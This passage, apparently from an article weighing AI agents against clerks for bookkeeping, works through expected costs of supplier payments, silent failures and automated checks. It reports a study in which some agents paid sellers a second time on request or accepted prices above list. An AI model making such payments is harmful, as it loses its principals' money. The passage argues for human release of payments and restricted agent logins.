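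Using a program to compare each changed field with the request may be quicker than running a larger test. This works well for a new address or telephone number, but less well when the agent has to judge whether two records describe the same customer, or whether a new customer is a company or a person. The firm can leave those updates with its staff.

**Paying suppliers.** In the same invented test, the agent completed 88 of 100 supplier bills at $3.00 per attempt, a higher completion rate than any agent has achieved on the long-workflow benchmarks. But seven of the failures were silent, so the agent would be a poor choice for working unchecked. If a missed error costs $2,000 and a clerk can enter a bill for $12, the agent's expected cost is $144 per bill.

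A program that checks each bill for $1 and catches nine in ten of the silent failures would lower the agent's expected cost to about $19 per bill. A clerk who makes an expensive mistake in one bill out of 200 costs $22 on average, so the agent would be slightly cheaper. The two would cost the same if the clerk made such a mistake in roughly one bill in 250. With this check in place, the decision depends as much on the clerk's error rate as on the agent's, and a firm that has never measured its clerks' error rate can't make it with confidence.

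Whether to let an agent release the money is a separate decision. In Chen and colleagues' test, the best current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none overspent or made a wrong payment. Across all 12 models, however, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment, and they accepted a price above the seller's list price in 60 of 343 cases. The sums were fractions of a dollar, each model attempted each task once, and the agents paid through web requests instead of a bank's website. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which sells access to models through the gateway they used.

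An agent that succeeds 79 times in 80 could still have a true failure rate of up to 7%, which is far too high for payments that a firm may not get back. The agent can enter the bill and attach the invoice, using a login that can't release payments or change a supplier's bank details. A person compares the payee, account and amount with the firm's records before releasing the money.
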